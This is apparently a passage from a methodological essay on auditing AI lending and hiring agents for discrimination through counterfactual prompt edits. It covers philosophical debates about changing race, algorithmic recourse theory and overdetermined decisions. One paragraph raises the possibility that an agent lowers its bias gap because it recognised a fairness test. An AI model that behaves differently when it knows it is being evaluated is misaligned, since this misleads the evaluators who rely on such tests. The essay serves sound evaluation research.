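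In the second row, the stated income replaces the guess and leaves only the direct effect. The third row includes the effect of an unexpected income. An income of $54,000 is $4,000 below the agent's guess for Emily and $4,000 above its guess for Lakisha. If the agent treats the higher-than-expected income as a sign of an unusually reliable borrower and raises Lakisha's approval rate by 3 points, the gap reverses. The last row resembles the Coca-Cola result, in which a stated number became the only factor that affected the decision.

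Each total is correct for its own prompt, so the evaluator has to choose the prompt that fits the use. If the lender's form always asks for income, the test should include it. If applicants often leave the box empty, they face the 10-point gap. That gap would be harmful even though it comes from missing information. Economists call it statistical discrimination when a decision-maker uses group membership as a stand-in for a fact about the individual. A woman who earns $58,000 is still harmed if the agent rejects her because of a mistaken guess about her income.

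The evaluator could also borrow Gui and Toubia's remedy and tell the agent that a random draw chose the name. An agent that used this information would stop guessing income from the name, and the gap would fall from 10 points to 2. But the gap might also fall because the agent had recognised a fairness test. Gui and Toubia say that hiding the design from human participants keeps them from adjusting their behaviour and keeps the situation lifelike, but they don't measure what a language model test loses by revealing it. As a control, the evaluator could run a third version that says a random draw chose the application number. If that sentence also shrinks the gap, awareness of the experiment is part of the explanation. Real applicants' names are not drawn at random, so the results without the announcement are the ones that show how the agent behaves in actual use.

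### Can an evaluator switch race and nothing else?

Suppose a test avoids all these problems and finds that a hiring agent shortlists candidates with Black-sounding names 4 percentage points less often than candidates with White-sounding names. The gap holds across many names, exceeds the effect of a baseline rewording, and does not depend on guesses about income or age. Legal scholars and philosophers have long debated whether it makes sense to call such a gap the effect of race.

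In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that an experimenter cannot change a person's race while keeping everything else about the person the same. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up to find out how New York treats a white man. Both the sketch and a name swap assume that such a change is possible.

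Statisticians had already objected that nobody can change a person's race and leave everything else the same. By the age of 23, a person has acquired an education, a way of speaking and a sense of humour while living as a member of a particular race, so it is unclear who the white Eddie Murphy would be. Kohler-Hausmann's objection would stand even if the change were possible. It rests on the view, which most scholars of race say they hold, that racial categories are products of history, including slavery, segregation and immigration law, and not of biology. Skin colour and names matter because that history gave them a meaning. An experimenter who says that only race has changed must therefore treat race as only its outward signs.

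Kohler-Hausmann illustrates this with an imaginary island where Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. A visiting anthropologist could swap the cape and stick between two people and see who steps aside. But without knowing what it is to be a Royal there, the anthropologist would not understand the behaviour and might mistake it for a local habit of sharing narrow pavements. Kohler-Hausmann calls the missing account a constitutive explanation, one that explains what something does by what it consists of. For example, a glass breaks when a spoon strikes it, but also because it is fragile, and its fragility lies in its molecular structure.

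She also argues that the word "discrimination" both describes an act and condemns it. Employers may turn people down for many arbitrary reasons. Singling out race as a wrongful reason requires a moral view about how people should treat each other, given what race is in their society, and no experiment supplies that view.

On this account, the 4-point gap shows that the agent responds to a sign of race. Showing that the agent discriminates also requires explaining what the sign means and why responding to it in this setting is unfair. That explanation is not hard to give for a name swap in hiring. Kohler-Hausmann does not reject audits as such, and she writes that they need not claim to have isolated the effect of race. Her argument is a stronger objection to the phrase "the effect of race, all else equal" than to the experiment.

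Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, extend these doubts to software. In their example, an algorithm rejects a mortgage application from Nora, who earns $40,000. One explanation is that she would have got the loan if she had earned $60,000. Another is that she would have got it if she had not been Latina. Both explanations have the same form, but the second requires a version of Nora who differs only in ethnicity. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that only an outdated biological view of race makes such a person easy to imagine. They raise the same objection to counterfactual fairness, which requires an algorithm to give a person the same decision she would have received if she belonged to another group.

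Kasirzadeh and Smart also object that such comparisons depend on a vague idea of similarity. Philosophers often judge a counterfactual by looking at the possible worlds most like the actual one, but people can disagree about which worlds those are. A prompt-edit test avoids part of this problem because the evaluator writes and runs both files, so the two texts can be compared exactly. But describing the second file as Nora's application if she were not Latina is still vague, because the test can't show whether that woman would speak Spanish, live at the same address or have the same employer. Kasirzadeh and Smart recommend that designers state what they take race to be, which facts they hold fixed and why, and whom they consulted.

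### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

In 2011, James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed a way around the problem that researchers cannot change anyone's race. As Kohler-Hausmann describes it, they make the decision-maker the subject of the experiment instead of the applicant. The treatment is the applicant's race as the decision-maker perceives it, which a researcher can change. It occurs when the decision-maker first learns the applicant's race, and everything fixed before then, such as schooling and work history, can stay the same.

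A language model meets some of the proposal's assumptions better than people do. The perception has to be the same for every decision-maker, which is less of a worry with one model than with a hundred recruiters. One decision must not affect another, and separate calls to a model without memory satisfy that. It must also not matter how the perception arises, but Tonneau and colleagues got inconsistent results from different signals of race, which counts against this assumption. They studied advice to users rather than hiring, but their results give no reason to expect that a name, a college and a ticked box would produce the same perception.

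If the assumptions hold, the 4-point gap shows that perceiving a candidate as Black lowered her chances at this stage. It doesn't measure any earlier effect of race on her chances. Weinberger illustrates this with a graph in which race affects hiring both directly and through qualifications. The recruiter's perception can account for the direct path but not for the applicant's qualifications.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the proposal doesn't answer the main question, which is what someone perceives when they perceive race. They describe an anthropologist, Ursula, who shows people in a society that believes in witches a woman waving a small stick and moving her lips. In one version the woman has warts and a pointed hat, and in the other she has neither. The audience sees a witch casting a spell in the first version and a woman talking to herself with a twig in her hand in the second,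 although Ursula might say that she held the stick and the words constant and changed only the perception of witchhood.

The same can happen with a case file. Researchers usually write the effect of perceived race as the average of

Y(D = b, X = x) − Y(D = w, X = x)

where Y is the decision, D is the perceived race, Black or white, and X is everything else in the file. The formula treats x as the same thing in both terms. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give the example of two people arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn. Stating the location makes the two files alike in one respect, but a prosecutor may find the Black suspect's presence there unremarkable and the white suspect's presence odd. Similarly, a record with no previous arrests may seem more notable for someone whose group faces a higher risk of arrest. The third row of the lending table works in the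 same way.

This is partly a psychological claim that an evaluator can check. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite an older finding that people were more likely to describe a push as violent when they believed the person pushing was Black. An evaluator could ask a model how impressive a particular degree is, or how serious a particular employment gap is, under each name. If the answers match, the worry is weaker for that model, though the model may still interpret the facts differently when it decides.

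The rest of their argument is about values, and it applies to the models that favour Black-sounding names. Suppose a model gives such a candidate more credit for the same résumé because it assumes she overcame more obstacles. Gao and colleagues would count the resulting gap as a failure of equal treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would reply that this verdict rests on a moral position, that identical résumés deserve identical treatment whatever their owners went through. Nobody has shown that the models reason in this way. But the gap would be the same size whichever view is right, so more data on it cannot settle the disagreement. Employers must also follow the law, which sets its own standard.

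### Components and signals

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks", made up of elements such as names, dialect, neighbourhood and skin colour. A researcher can change some of these elements, but not the whole bundle. On this view, the 4-point gap is the effect of changing one element. It does not measure the effects of the others or show how they combine. This view fits the finding that different signals of race give different results.

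Weinberger objects that the bundle does not explain why the experiment works. Bertrand and Mullainathan did not change names arbitrarily. They chose names that carry information about race, and the result would mean little if employers had failed to notice. A name is therefore better described as a signal of race than as a part of it. In his scheme, a category C affects an outcome Y through a signal S:

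C → S → Y

A signal manipulation sets a signal S, such as an applicant's name, to the value it would normally have if C, such as the applicant's race, were different, without changing C. Changing Greg to Jamal tests the effect of race because the applicant might well have had a name like Jamal if he were Black. An ordinary intervention on S would set it without regard to C.

Weinberger accepts that race is a social construct but denies that this rules out such tests. He compares race with the authenticity of a painting. An original sells for far more than a near-perfect copy only because of how a society values art, and nobody can turn a forgery into an original. Yet a researcher can test whether authenticity affects the price by telling buyers that an original is a forgery. Swapping the cape and stick is likewise a good test of whether islanders give way to Royals, even if it doesn't explain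 why the island has Royals. He adds that claims of discrimination need some such test. If an applicant would have been treated the same had she been of another race, her claim that the decision was racially discriminatory is much weaker.

For Weinberger, then, the 4-point gap shows that race affects shortlisting along the path from the name to the decision. He concedes that the method cannot separate race from class, because choosing the names already assumes some way of telling the two apart. An evaluator who picks upper-class White names and working-class Black ones confounds race with class.

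The method also needs a short list of signals. Weinberger describes a play that restaged the first 2016 US presidential debate with the candidates' sexes reversed and their words and gestures copied. Many in the audience disliked the male version of Hillary Clinton more than they had disliked Clinton, and wondered, for example, why he smiled so much. This reaction doesn't show that Clinton had not suffered from sexism, because people interpret a smile differently on a man and on a woman. Perhaps the actor should have smiled less, and then perhaps the script needed changes too. If almost everything is a signal, changing the signals means replacing the person, and the question no longer has a clear meaning.

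This creates a trade-off for evaluators, because the more closely a test file resembles what the agent will see at work, the harder it is to say what a name swap has changed. In a brief, invented profile, the name is nearly the only clue to the candidate's race, so changing it cleanly changes the racial signal. A real résumé or interview transcript contains many more clues, as the Texas school applications showed. Changing only the name in such a file makes the clues conflict, while changing every clue leaves little of the original applicant.

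### Race as a summary of other facts

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, try to keep both the idea that race is a cause and the idea that it is made up of social facts. They attribute the dispute over these ideas to putting race and its components into a single causal model. A structural causal model requires that an experimenter could, at least in principle, change each variable without directly changing the others, and race and its components cannot meet that condition.

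Their solution is to use two models at different levels of detail. For example, a bird might learn to peck at anything red. In a detailed model, it pecks at crimson and scarlet objects but not at cyan or turquoise ones. In a simpler model, it pecks at red objects but not at blue ones. Changing an object from red to blue always changes its shade too, but redness can still be the cause of the pecking. The simpler model is a good summary as long as every way of changing red to blue has the same effect on the bird, a condition called causal consistency.

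In the same way, race could summarise detailed facts about appearance, ancestry, name, schooling and social position. The 4-point gap would then measure the effect of race if changing the name has the same effect as other changes that amount to a change of race. Mossé and colleagues give the example of replacing Greg with Jamal or replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university. Both edits change the race a reader would most likely assume, but they may not affect the decision equally. The second is also a compound edit, because the universities differ in prestige.

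One advantage of this approach is that an evaluator can test its main assumption. Suppose changing the name lowers the shortlisting rate by 4 points, switching between two colleges of similar standing lowers it by 1, and changing a volunteering entry raises it by 2. These results don't give a single effect of race, so someone has to decide whether to report the three figures separately or combine them, and if so, how. Tonneau and colleagues' results for language models point towards separate figures.

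Even a consistent effect might concern the wrong people. A résumé that is typical of men named Greg may be rare among men named Jamal, so the test compares a large group with a tiny one. Mossé and colleagues do not think this always matters. An evaluator may believe that Black graduates of mostly white schools deserve the same opportunities as their classmates, and the unusual comparison is the right way to test for that. But the evaluator has to choose the comparison deliberately. The choice matters most for null results, because equal treatment of Greg and Jamal on a résumé from a mostly white school leaves other comparisons untested. To conclude that there is no discrimination, the evaluator would have to test every morally relevant comparison.

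The choice of what to hold fixed can decide a case by itself. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court considered an employer who had fired a man for being gay. Under the legal test the majority described, courts "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The majority compared the man with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenting justices compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

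An evaluator faces the same choice when a woman's application mentions her husband. Changing only the applicant's sex makes the applicant a gay man. Changing the husband to a wife as well keeps the applicant straight. If a hiring agent rejects the first version and accepts the second, the two edits support opposite conclusions about whether it treats men and women alike, and the evaluator can't tell from the agent's output which edit was right.

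Mossé and colleagues also distinguish two questions about discrimination, both of which they regard as causal. The first is how an applicant would have fared as a member of another race. The second, more radical question is how she would have fared if race itself had a different meaning, for instance if it had no connection with wealth or schooling. A name swap addresses only the first, because it doesn't change the associations the agent learned for each name in training.

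## What recourse theory says about features that depend on one another

Everyone agrees that the same applicant could have had more or less savings or debt, so these features don't raise the puzzles that race does. But changing one of them usually changes others, and the theory of algorithmic recourse has worked out the consequences, mostly for classifiers that read a table of numbers. Its main criticism is of researchers who change one feature, hold the rest fixed and offer the result as advice. A prompt-edit test makes the same kind of change, so the criticism might seem to apply to it too.

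### The nearest counterfactual

In 2017 lawyers were arguing over whether the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed a kind of explanation that a lender could give without revealing how its model works. The lender might tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. They hoped such statements would help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time.

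An ideal explanation changes the person's data as little as possible. To find one, a program leaves the model f alone and searches for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real input, y′ is the desired output and d is the distance between two inputs. The program raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. As a first choice of distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

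d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The sum runs over the features k. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, the typical gap between people's values for feature k and the median value. Dividing by it makes a given change count for less when people differ widely on that feature. Adding up absolute differences favours answers that change only one or two features, which are easier to explain.

Wachter and colleagues tried this on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They asked what would have given each of five students an average prediction. With a distance that ignored the features' different scales, one student needed an impossible grade average of 8.4. With the distance above, a Black student who had scored 28 in the exam needed to have scored 33.5 and to be white. The other Black student's explanation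 also changed race, which is direct evidence that the network used it. The same network made the white students' predictions, but their explanations changed only the exam score, so an explanation that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the network did not use race.

None of this needs a causal model of the students. Wachter and colleagues' method treats the features as independent, an assumption they call naive but defend. Explanations can help people find mistakes in their files, and one entry can be wrong while the others are right. Accurate causal models are also hard to build and harder to explain to the public. Their main argument is that a counterfactual explanation describes what a decision-maker's belief depends on, whether or not the belief is true. If someone trusts a person only because she is a Capricorn, it is correct to say that he would not trust her if she had another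 star sign, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty.

### From an explanation to advice

That defence works for understanding a decision, but less well for changing the next one. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that a counterfactual explanation describes a destination without giving the route. Researchers who turned such explanations into advice had made two assumptions, usually without stating them:

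- A person can reach the new set of features by changing exactly the features that differ.
- The further the new features are from the old ones, the more effort the change takes.

The first assumption holds if no feature affects another. It also holds if the person actively keeps the other features unchanged, but then the second assumption fails, because keeping a feature unchanged can take effort and the distance treats it as taking none.

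Karimi and colleagues prove when an isolated change is guaranteed to work. Suppose a person sets the features that differ to the values in the explanation and does nothing else. In general, she ends up with exactly the features in the explanation if and only if the changed features have no descendants, meaning that no other feature depends on them, directly or through a chain of causes. In that case the model will approve her, because it approves that set of features. If there are descendants, they change too, and her features no longer match the explanation. The advice may still work, but the explanation doesn't guarantee it.

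Their replacement searches over actions instead of destinations:

minimise cost(A), subject to h(x_A) = approval

A is a set of interventions, h is the classifier and x_A is the person's features after she has acted. Calculating x_A takes the usual three steps of a counterfactual. If background factors simply add to each equation, a feature that she does not act on becomes

new value = old value + f(new causes) − f(old causes)

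where f is the part of the equation that depends on the feature's causes. Karimi and colleagues call the cheapest successful action a minimal intervention. If the equations are right, it never costs more than an isolated change that works, because the search also considers that change.

### A raise that is enough and a raise that never is

In Karimi and colleagues' main example, a lender adds an applicant's salary to five times her bank balance and approves the loan if the total reaches $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, so her total is $200,000. If she changes only one number, she needs a balance of $30,000 or a salary of $100,000.

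But people in this example save 30% of their salary:

balance = 0.3 × salary + background factor

Her salary accounts for $22,500 of her balance, and the remaining $2,500 is her background factor. Each extra dollar of salary adds $1 to the lender's total directly and $1.50 through her savings, or $2.50 in all. She is $25,000 short, so a $10,000 raise (25,000 / 2.5), to $85,000, is enough.

| Change | Salary | Balance | Lender's total |
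|---|---|---|---|
| None | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| Balance only | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 |
| Salary only, with the balance held still | $100,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 |
| Smaller raise, with savings following | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 |

The equations imply that an applicant who aimed for a salary of $100,000 would be seeking a raise two and a half times as large as she needs. Karimi and colleagues also calculate that the $10,000 raise takes about half the effort of adding $5,000 to the balance. This is less convincing because they measure effort as a share of each feature's range, and salaries vary more than balances in their simulated data. Real applicants may find it easier to save $5,000 than to get a $10,000 raise. The equation also leaves out the time she would need to earn and save the extra $3,000.

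The same pattern appeared in a German credit dataset. For a 32-year-old man who had asked for $1,938, the isolated change was to wait until he was 38, while the minimal intervention was to wait one year and ask for $800 less. Across 50 rejected applicants, isolated changes required on average 39% more effort than minimal interventions with one classifier and 65% more with another. These differences depend on the linear equations the team fitted to the data being correct.

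In these examples, the isolated change requires too much of people. It can also fail to change the decision. Suppose a lender's model approves a loan if the applicant's income minus twice her debt is at least 30, with amounts in thousands of dollars. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10 scores 20. Editing only her income to 50 raises the score to 30, and the model approves the edited application. But suppose her debt rises by $0.60 for each extra dollar of income, perhaps because she takes out a car loan to reach a better-paid job. Her debt is then 16 and her score is 50 − 32 = 18, so the model rejects her, and she is further from approval than she was before the raise.

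If her debt rises by r for each extra unit of income, each extra unit changes her score by 1 − 2r. She needs 10 more points, so she needs a raise of 10 / (1 − 2r).

| Extra debt per unit of extra income | Income she needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 90 |
| 0.5 or more | No income is enough |

If she instead pays off 5 of her debt, her score is 40 − 10 = 30 and the model approves her. Nothing else in this example depends on debt, so the isolated change is also good advice.

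An evaluator who edits the income from 40 to 50 can correctly report that the model would approve the edited application, whatever the value of r. But it would be a mistake to tell the applicant that a raise to 50 will get her the loan.

### What a feature leaves out

Advice to raise one feature can mislead when the way a person raises it also changes another. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) gives the example of a lender that considers income and length of employment. An applicant can increase her income by moving to a better-paid job, which resets her length of employment to zero, or by waiting for a raise, which lengthens it. Changing jobs can leave her short of approval despite her higher income, while waiting can get her approved with a smaller increase than the lender's explanation specified. If the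 explanation mentions only income, she has no reason to think that changing jobs is risky.

Setting income to a new value in a causal model therefore has no single result unless the model specifies how the income rose. Epidemiologists face the same problem when a treatment has multiple versions. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that one action can change several features at once but leave such actions to later work.

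Barocas and colleagues identify three further assumptions behind this kind of advice. Lenders have to put different features on a common scale, which they usually take from their own data. One lender might treat an extra year in a job as equivalent to $5,000 of income and another as equivalent to $10,000, so they would give the same person different advice. The advice also ignores the rest of an applicant's life, so it may tell her to stay in a job she needs to leave for better health insurance. Finally, it assumes that the model stays the same and that going beyond the recommended change does no harm. But lenders retrain their models, sometimes before an applicant has had time to act, and a model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so she could stay too long.

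Advice chosen with the individual in mind can conceal discrimination. Karimi and colleagues distinguish features that people can change directly, such as a bank balance, from those that change only when other features do, such as a credit score, and those that nobody can change, such as race. Useful advice mentions only the first kind. Barocas and colleagues warn that it might lead a person to believe that she controlled the outcome when the decision depended largely on race. An evaluator who wants to detect discrimination therefore has to edit the features that useful advice leaves out, including race.

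US credit law requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal. Official guidance suggests that lenders can list the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those who just passed. Changing the applicant's weakest factor is not necessarily the easiest way to reverse the decision. Likewise, if editing a factor in a prompt flips the decision, that is poor evidence that the factor counted most against the applicant.

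### Advice without the true equations

Minimal interventions are better than isolated changes only if one knows the structural equations. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that if the changed features have descendants, guaranteeing recourse requires the true equations, whatever the amount or type of data.

*Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives a simple example with two causal models, which we can imagine as describing a training course. An applicant needs a test score of at least 1. Her score without the course is U, a background factor that follows a bell curve centred on zero. With the course, her score is 1 + U under the first model and 1 − U under the second. Because the bell curve is symmetric, both models predict the same spread of scores among people who take the course, and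 the same spread among people who do not. Even a randomised trial cannot distinguish the models, because it observes each person either with the course or without it. But for an applicant who scored 0.5 without the course, the first model predicts that she would score 1.5 with it and pass, while the second predicts that she would score 0.5 and fail again.

The second model is strange because it implies that the course would turn the strongest applicants into the weakest. Most people would reject it, probably rightly, but they would be relying on their judgement about how courses work rather than on the data.

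More ordinary errors can also make recommendations fail. Karimi, von Kügelgen and their co-authors simulated loan applicants with seven features, some of them related by curves. They told each method which features affected which, but not the equations. When they fitted straight lines and recommended the smallest change that should suffice, only 19% of the recommendations worked with one lender's classifier, though 80% and 94% worked with two others. A method that averaged over many possible curves and left a margin for error succeeded every time with all three, but it required slightly larger changes from the applicant and depended on knowing the direction of every causal link.

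Real data often leave the direction of causation uncertain as well. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) describes a mortgage applicant whose savings might reduce her debt, or whose debt might prevent her from saving. Both causal graphs fit the same data, but the easiest action under each graph fails if the other is correct. She can avoid this by changing both her savings and her debt, which takes somewhat more effort but works whichever one affects the other.

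That solution becomes harder to find as the number of possible graphs grows. In a simulation with 20 features and 1,000 applicants, Li and colleagues found an action that seemed to work under every candidate graph for only 341 people, and it worked for 251 of them (74%). When they allowed actions that failed under some of the graphs, they could offer one to 436 people, but it worked for only 184 (42%).

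### One person or people like her

The loan applicant with $25,000 in the bank had saved $2,500 more than the equation predicts for her salary. The calculation that led to $85,000 included the same extra $2,500 at the new salary. A lender that used only the average effect of setting salaries to a given level would expect her to have savings of $25,500 at a salary of $85,000. That gives a total of $212,500, which is too low, so the lender would tell her to aim for $90,000. In causal terms, the $85,000 figure comes from a counterfactual about her, while the $90,000 figure comes from an intervention on people in general.

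Plečko and colleagues argue that recourse needs some counterfactual reasoning as well as interventions. Their example has four yes-or-no features, which we can call a job, a clean credit record, an employer's reference and a co-signer. A lender requires three of the four. Only people with a job can get a reference, and half of employers are willing to give one. An applicant who has none of the four finds a job and a co-signer. What is her chance of approval?

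If she gets the job and the co-signer, the counterfactual gives her a chance of one half. She had no job before, so her lack of a reference is no evidence of whether an employer would give her one. Setting the job and the co-signer to "yes" and conditioning on her other features as they were, with no clean record and no reference, gives her a chance of zero, because she then has two of the four features.

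The example is a good argument against holding fixed a feature that the action can change, as an isolated edit does, but a weaker one against interventional reasoning in general. Karimi, von Kügelgen and their co-authors had already proposed an interventional method that holds fixed only the features the action cannot affect. In this example, that means conditioning on the credit record alone, and the answer is again one half. The two approaches differ when a feature that the action affects also reveals something about the person, as the extra $2,500 does.

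An exact counterfactual can also overstate an applicant's chance of success, because her circumstances may change before she applies again. Plečko and colleagues illustrate this with a student who scores 0 in an exam with a pass mark of 1. Attending office hours adds 1 point, so she would have passed if she had attended and everything else had been the same. But when she retakes the exam two weeks later, her ability is the same and her sleep and stress are different. In their model, her chance of passing the retake is 50%.

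Karimi, von Kügelgen and their co-authors suggested using counterfactuals when the background factors describe the person, and interventions when those factors describe circumstances that may change between applications. Plečko and colleagues combine the two by splitting the background factors into a part that stays the same and a part that changes. They also point out that people who apply twice provide data that ordinary trials lack, since the lender sees the same person before and after she acts.

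### Approval without improvement

Some actions get a person approved without lowering their actual risk. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) gives the example of a car insurer whose model has learned that minivans have fewer accidents. They have fewer because defensive drivers tend to buy them. A reckless driver who buys a minivan will get a lower predicted risk but drive as badly as before. If many reckless drivers follow advice to buy minivans, minivans stop being a sign of careful driving, and the advice stops working once the insurer retrains its model.

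*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) analyses this cycle mathematically. In its model, a lender publishes a scoring rule, applicants respond in the way that benefits them most, and the lender retrains on the results. Applicants might reduce their debts, which makes them more likely to repay, or open dummy credit card accounts, which improves only their scores. The paper proves that repeated retraining settles on a stable rule if applicants do not respond too strongly. In experiments on real and partly simulated credit data, lenders that accounted for the causal effects of applicants' actions arrived at rules that rewarded gaming less.

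König and colleagues would recommend only actions that improve both the prediction and the outcome it is meant to predict. This takes a causal model that includes the outcome itself, which is even more than Karimi and colleagues require. They do not apply this restriction to explanations for people who want to audit or contest a decision. The insurer's model should not reward minivans, so an auditor needs to know that it does, and an explanation for an auditor should therefore be as faithful to the model as possible. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) similarly describes counterfactual explanations without causal modelling as useful mainly for auditing and debugging. Karimi and colleagues also wanted to keep them for checking a model's fairness and robustness.

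### The inputs cause the output

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* why an audit can do without a causal model of the world. They distinguish a person's true features from the inputs entered into the algorithm. The two normally match, but an experimenter can change an input without changing the person. The algorithm calculates its output only from the inputs, so the inputs are the direct causes of the output. The experimenter needs no other causal fact, so it doesn't matter how the true features affect one another.

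Suppose an algorithm reads two features, each 0 or 1, and returns the first. In the population the two features are always equal and each value is equally common, so the average output is 0.5. If we learn that a person's second feature is 1, we expect an output of 1, because her first feature must also be 1. But if we set the second input to 1 and let the first vary as usual, the average output is still 0.5. The first calculation makes an irrelevant feature look important, while the second correctly gives it no effect. Janzing and colleagues criticised a proposal to use the first calculation in Shapley values, which divide credit for an output among the inputs.

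An evaluator could make the same mistake with Agent B, the lending agent that considers only savings. A propagated edit that removes the employment gap also raises savings, which changes the agent's decision. The evaluator might then wrongly conclude that Agent B penalises gaps. The isolated edit would reveal the error, because it removes the gap without changing savings and so leaves the decision the same. Adding a causal model of the applicant therefore gives a worse test of whether the agent penalises gaps.

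Isolated changes have a weakness even here, because they can produce inputs that never occur in practice. Varying the first feature while the second stays at 1 creates people with a 0 and a 1, who don't exist in the population. This does no harm when we know the algorithm's formula, but a trained model may behave erratically on such inputs because its training didn't cover them. Wachter and colleagues give an extreme case from image recognition, where changes too small for people to notice can make a classifier name a different object, apparently because the altered picture no longer quite resembles a real one. An evaluator can reduce this risk by choosing edits that leave the application believable. For example, someone with no employment gap and $5,000 in savings is an ordinary applicant, even if she is not the person the original applicant would have become.

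### Which of the three questions the critique reaches

The critique by Karimi and colleagues does not affect the question of what in the text a model responded to, for the reason Janzing and colleagues give.

The objection to treating features as independent applies fully to questions about what the model would have decided if the person's circumstances had been different. In the debt example, the edited application suggests the opposite of the applicant's real prospects, and no further testing of the model would reveal this. The objection does not apply when the edit corrects an error in the record. Suppose the lender's file says by mistake that the applicant was out of work for eight months. Correcting the file changes nothing else about her, so the isolated edit shows exactly what would have happened without the mistake. Wachter and colleagues had this use in mind when they treated features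 as independent.

For discrimination, the critique does not affect a rule against treating otherwise identical applications differently because of race, but it does affect a rule against practices that harm a group through features associated with membership, because that harm depends on how the features are related.

### Where text differs from a table

Recourse theory usually assumes that each feature has its own column. Changing the number in one column leaves the others as they were, and a classifier without a savings column cannot use savings. In a prompt, changing one feature can also change others, and a language model can take savings into account even when the prompt doesn't mention them.

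The inputs to a language model are tokens. The model may infer an employment gap from two dates, and a covering letter may mention the same period. If an evaluator changes the dates but not the letter, the edited application contradicts itself, and the model may react to the contradiction. Janzing and colleagues' argument still shows that the change in the text caused any consistent change in the decision, but not that the evaluator has described the change in the text correctly.

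A language model can also infer facts that the prompt leaves out, such as income from a name. If an application doesn't mention savings, removing a long employment gap may change the savings the model infers. The edit changes only one feature in the text, but its effect on the decision may include part of the dependence that a causal model would describe. That effect will also depend on the model's learned assumptions about household finances, which may be wrong.

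Distance is also harder to define for text. Wachter and colleagues could scale each number by how much it varies between people, but an eight-month gap and an informal tone have no obvious common scale. Mayne and colleagues could find the smallest change that flipped a decision because their tasks had few possible inputs. For a full application, an evaluator can say that a particular edit flipped the decision, but can rarely show that no smaller edit would have.

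Applicants can also change the text without changing anything it describes. In Arcuschin and colleagues' example, rewriting a casual request in a formal style was enough to win a loan. Rewriting a letter doesn't change the writer's income or debts, so the edit has no descendants among the facts of the case. If the result holds up over repeated runs, the isolated edit gives that applicant accurate advice without a causal model. As in the minivan example, though, following the advice does nothing to help her repay the loan.

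## Decisions with several sufficient reasons

Rewriting a casual letter in a formal style can turn a loan refusal into an approval only if nothing else in the application is enough for refusal. Many applications have two or more problems that are each serious enough for refusal, so correcting just one does not change the decision.

The eCFR's *§ 5.618 Restriction on assistance to families based on assets* bars a family from US public housing if its net assets exceed $100,000, a limit that rises with inflation, or if it owns a home it could live in and has the right to sell. Either condition is enough. Suppose a family has $140,000 in net assets, owns such a home, and meets every other requirement.

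| Version of the application | Net assets | Owns a suitable home | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | $140,000 | Yes | Refuses |
| Assets edited | $80,000 | Yes | Refuses |
| Home edited | $140,000 | No | Refuses |
| Both edited | $80,000 | No | Admits |

This is overdetermination, in which a decision has two or more causes and each would have been enough by itself. These two facts are the whole explanation for the decision, but an evaluator who edits one fact at a time sees no flips and would naturally conclude that neither matters.

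### Necessary and sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of facts that fixes the decision whatever the other facts are. The family's assets are one sufficient reason for the refusal, and its home is another. Adding the family's income to either would make a larger set that also fixes the decision, so the term usually covers only sets that would no longer fix the decision if any fact were removed. A fact is necessary if changing it alone can change the decision. This is possible only if the fact belongs to every sufficient reason, so neither the assets nor the home is necessary.

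These terms are not standard. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) uses "sufficient reason" for a change that is enough to alter the decision, which is almost the opposite of its meaning here. The paper also shows that whether a fact is necessary can depend on the value that replaces it. In its example, a program chooses an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day, with a friend who likes reading, it picks the cinema. Changing the temperature to hot switches the choice to the beach, but changing it to mild has no effect. Amgoud and Cooper call a fact necessary only if every other value would change the decision.

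If a single edit doesn't change the decision, there are therefore at least two possible explanations. Another fact may be enough for the refusal, or the edit may have been too small. For example, cutting the family's assets from $140,000 to $110,000 would be too small a change to get the family admitted, even if it owned no home.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, turned both ideas into tests of a language model's own decisions. For each fact they calculated two scores:

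- **Necessity:** the share of runs in which changing only that fact changes the decision.
- **Sufficiency:** the share of runs in which keeping that fact and removing the others preserves the decision.

In the housing example, the sufficiency test can detect both reasons that the necessity test misses. The assets and the home would each score 0 for necessity. Each would score 1 for sufficiency, provided that the missing facts do not themselves lead to a refusal.

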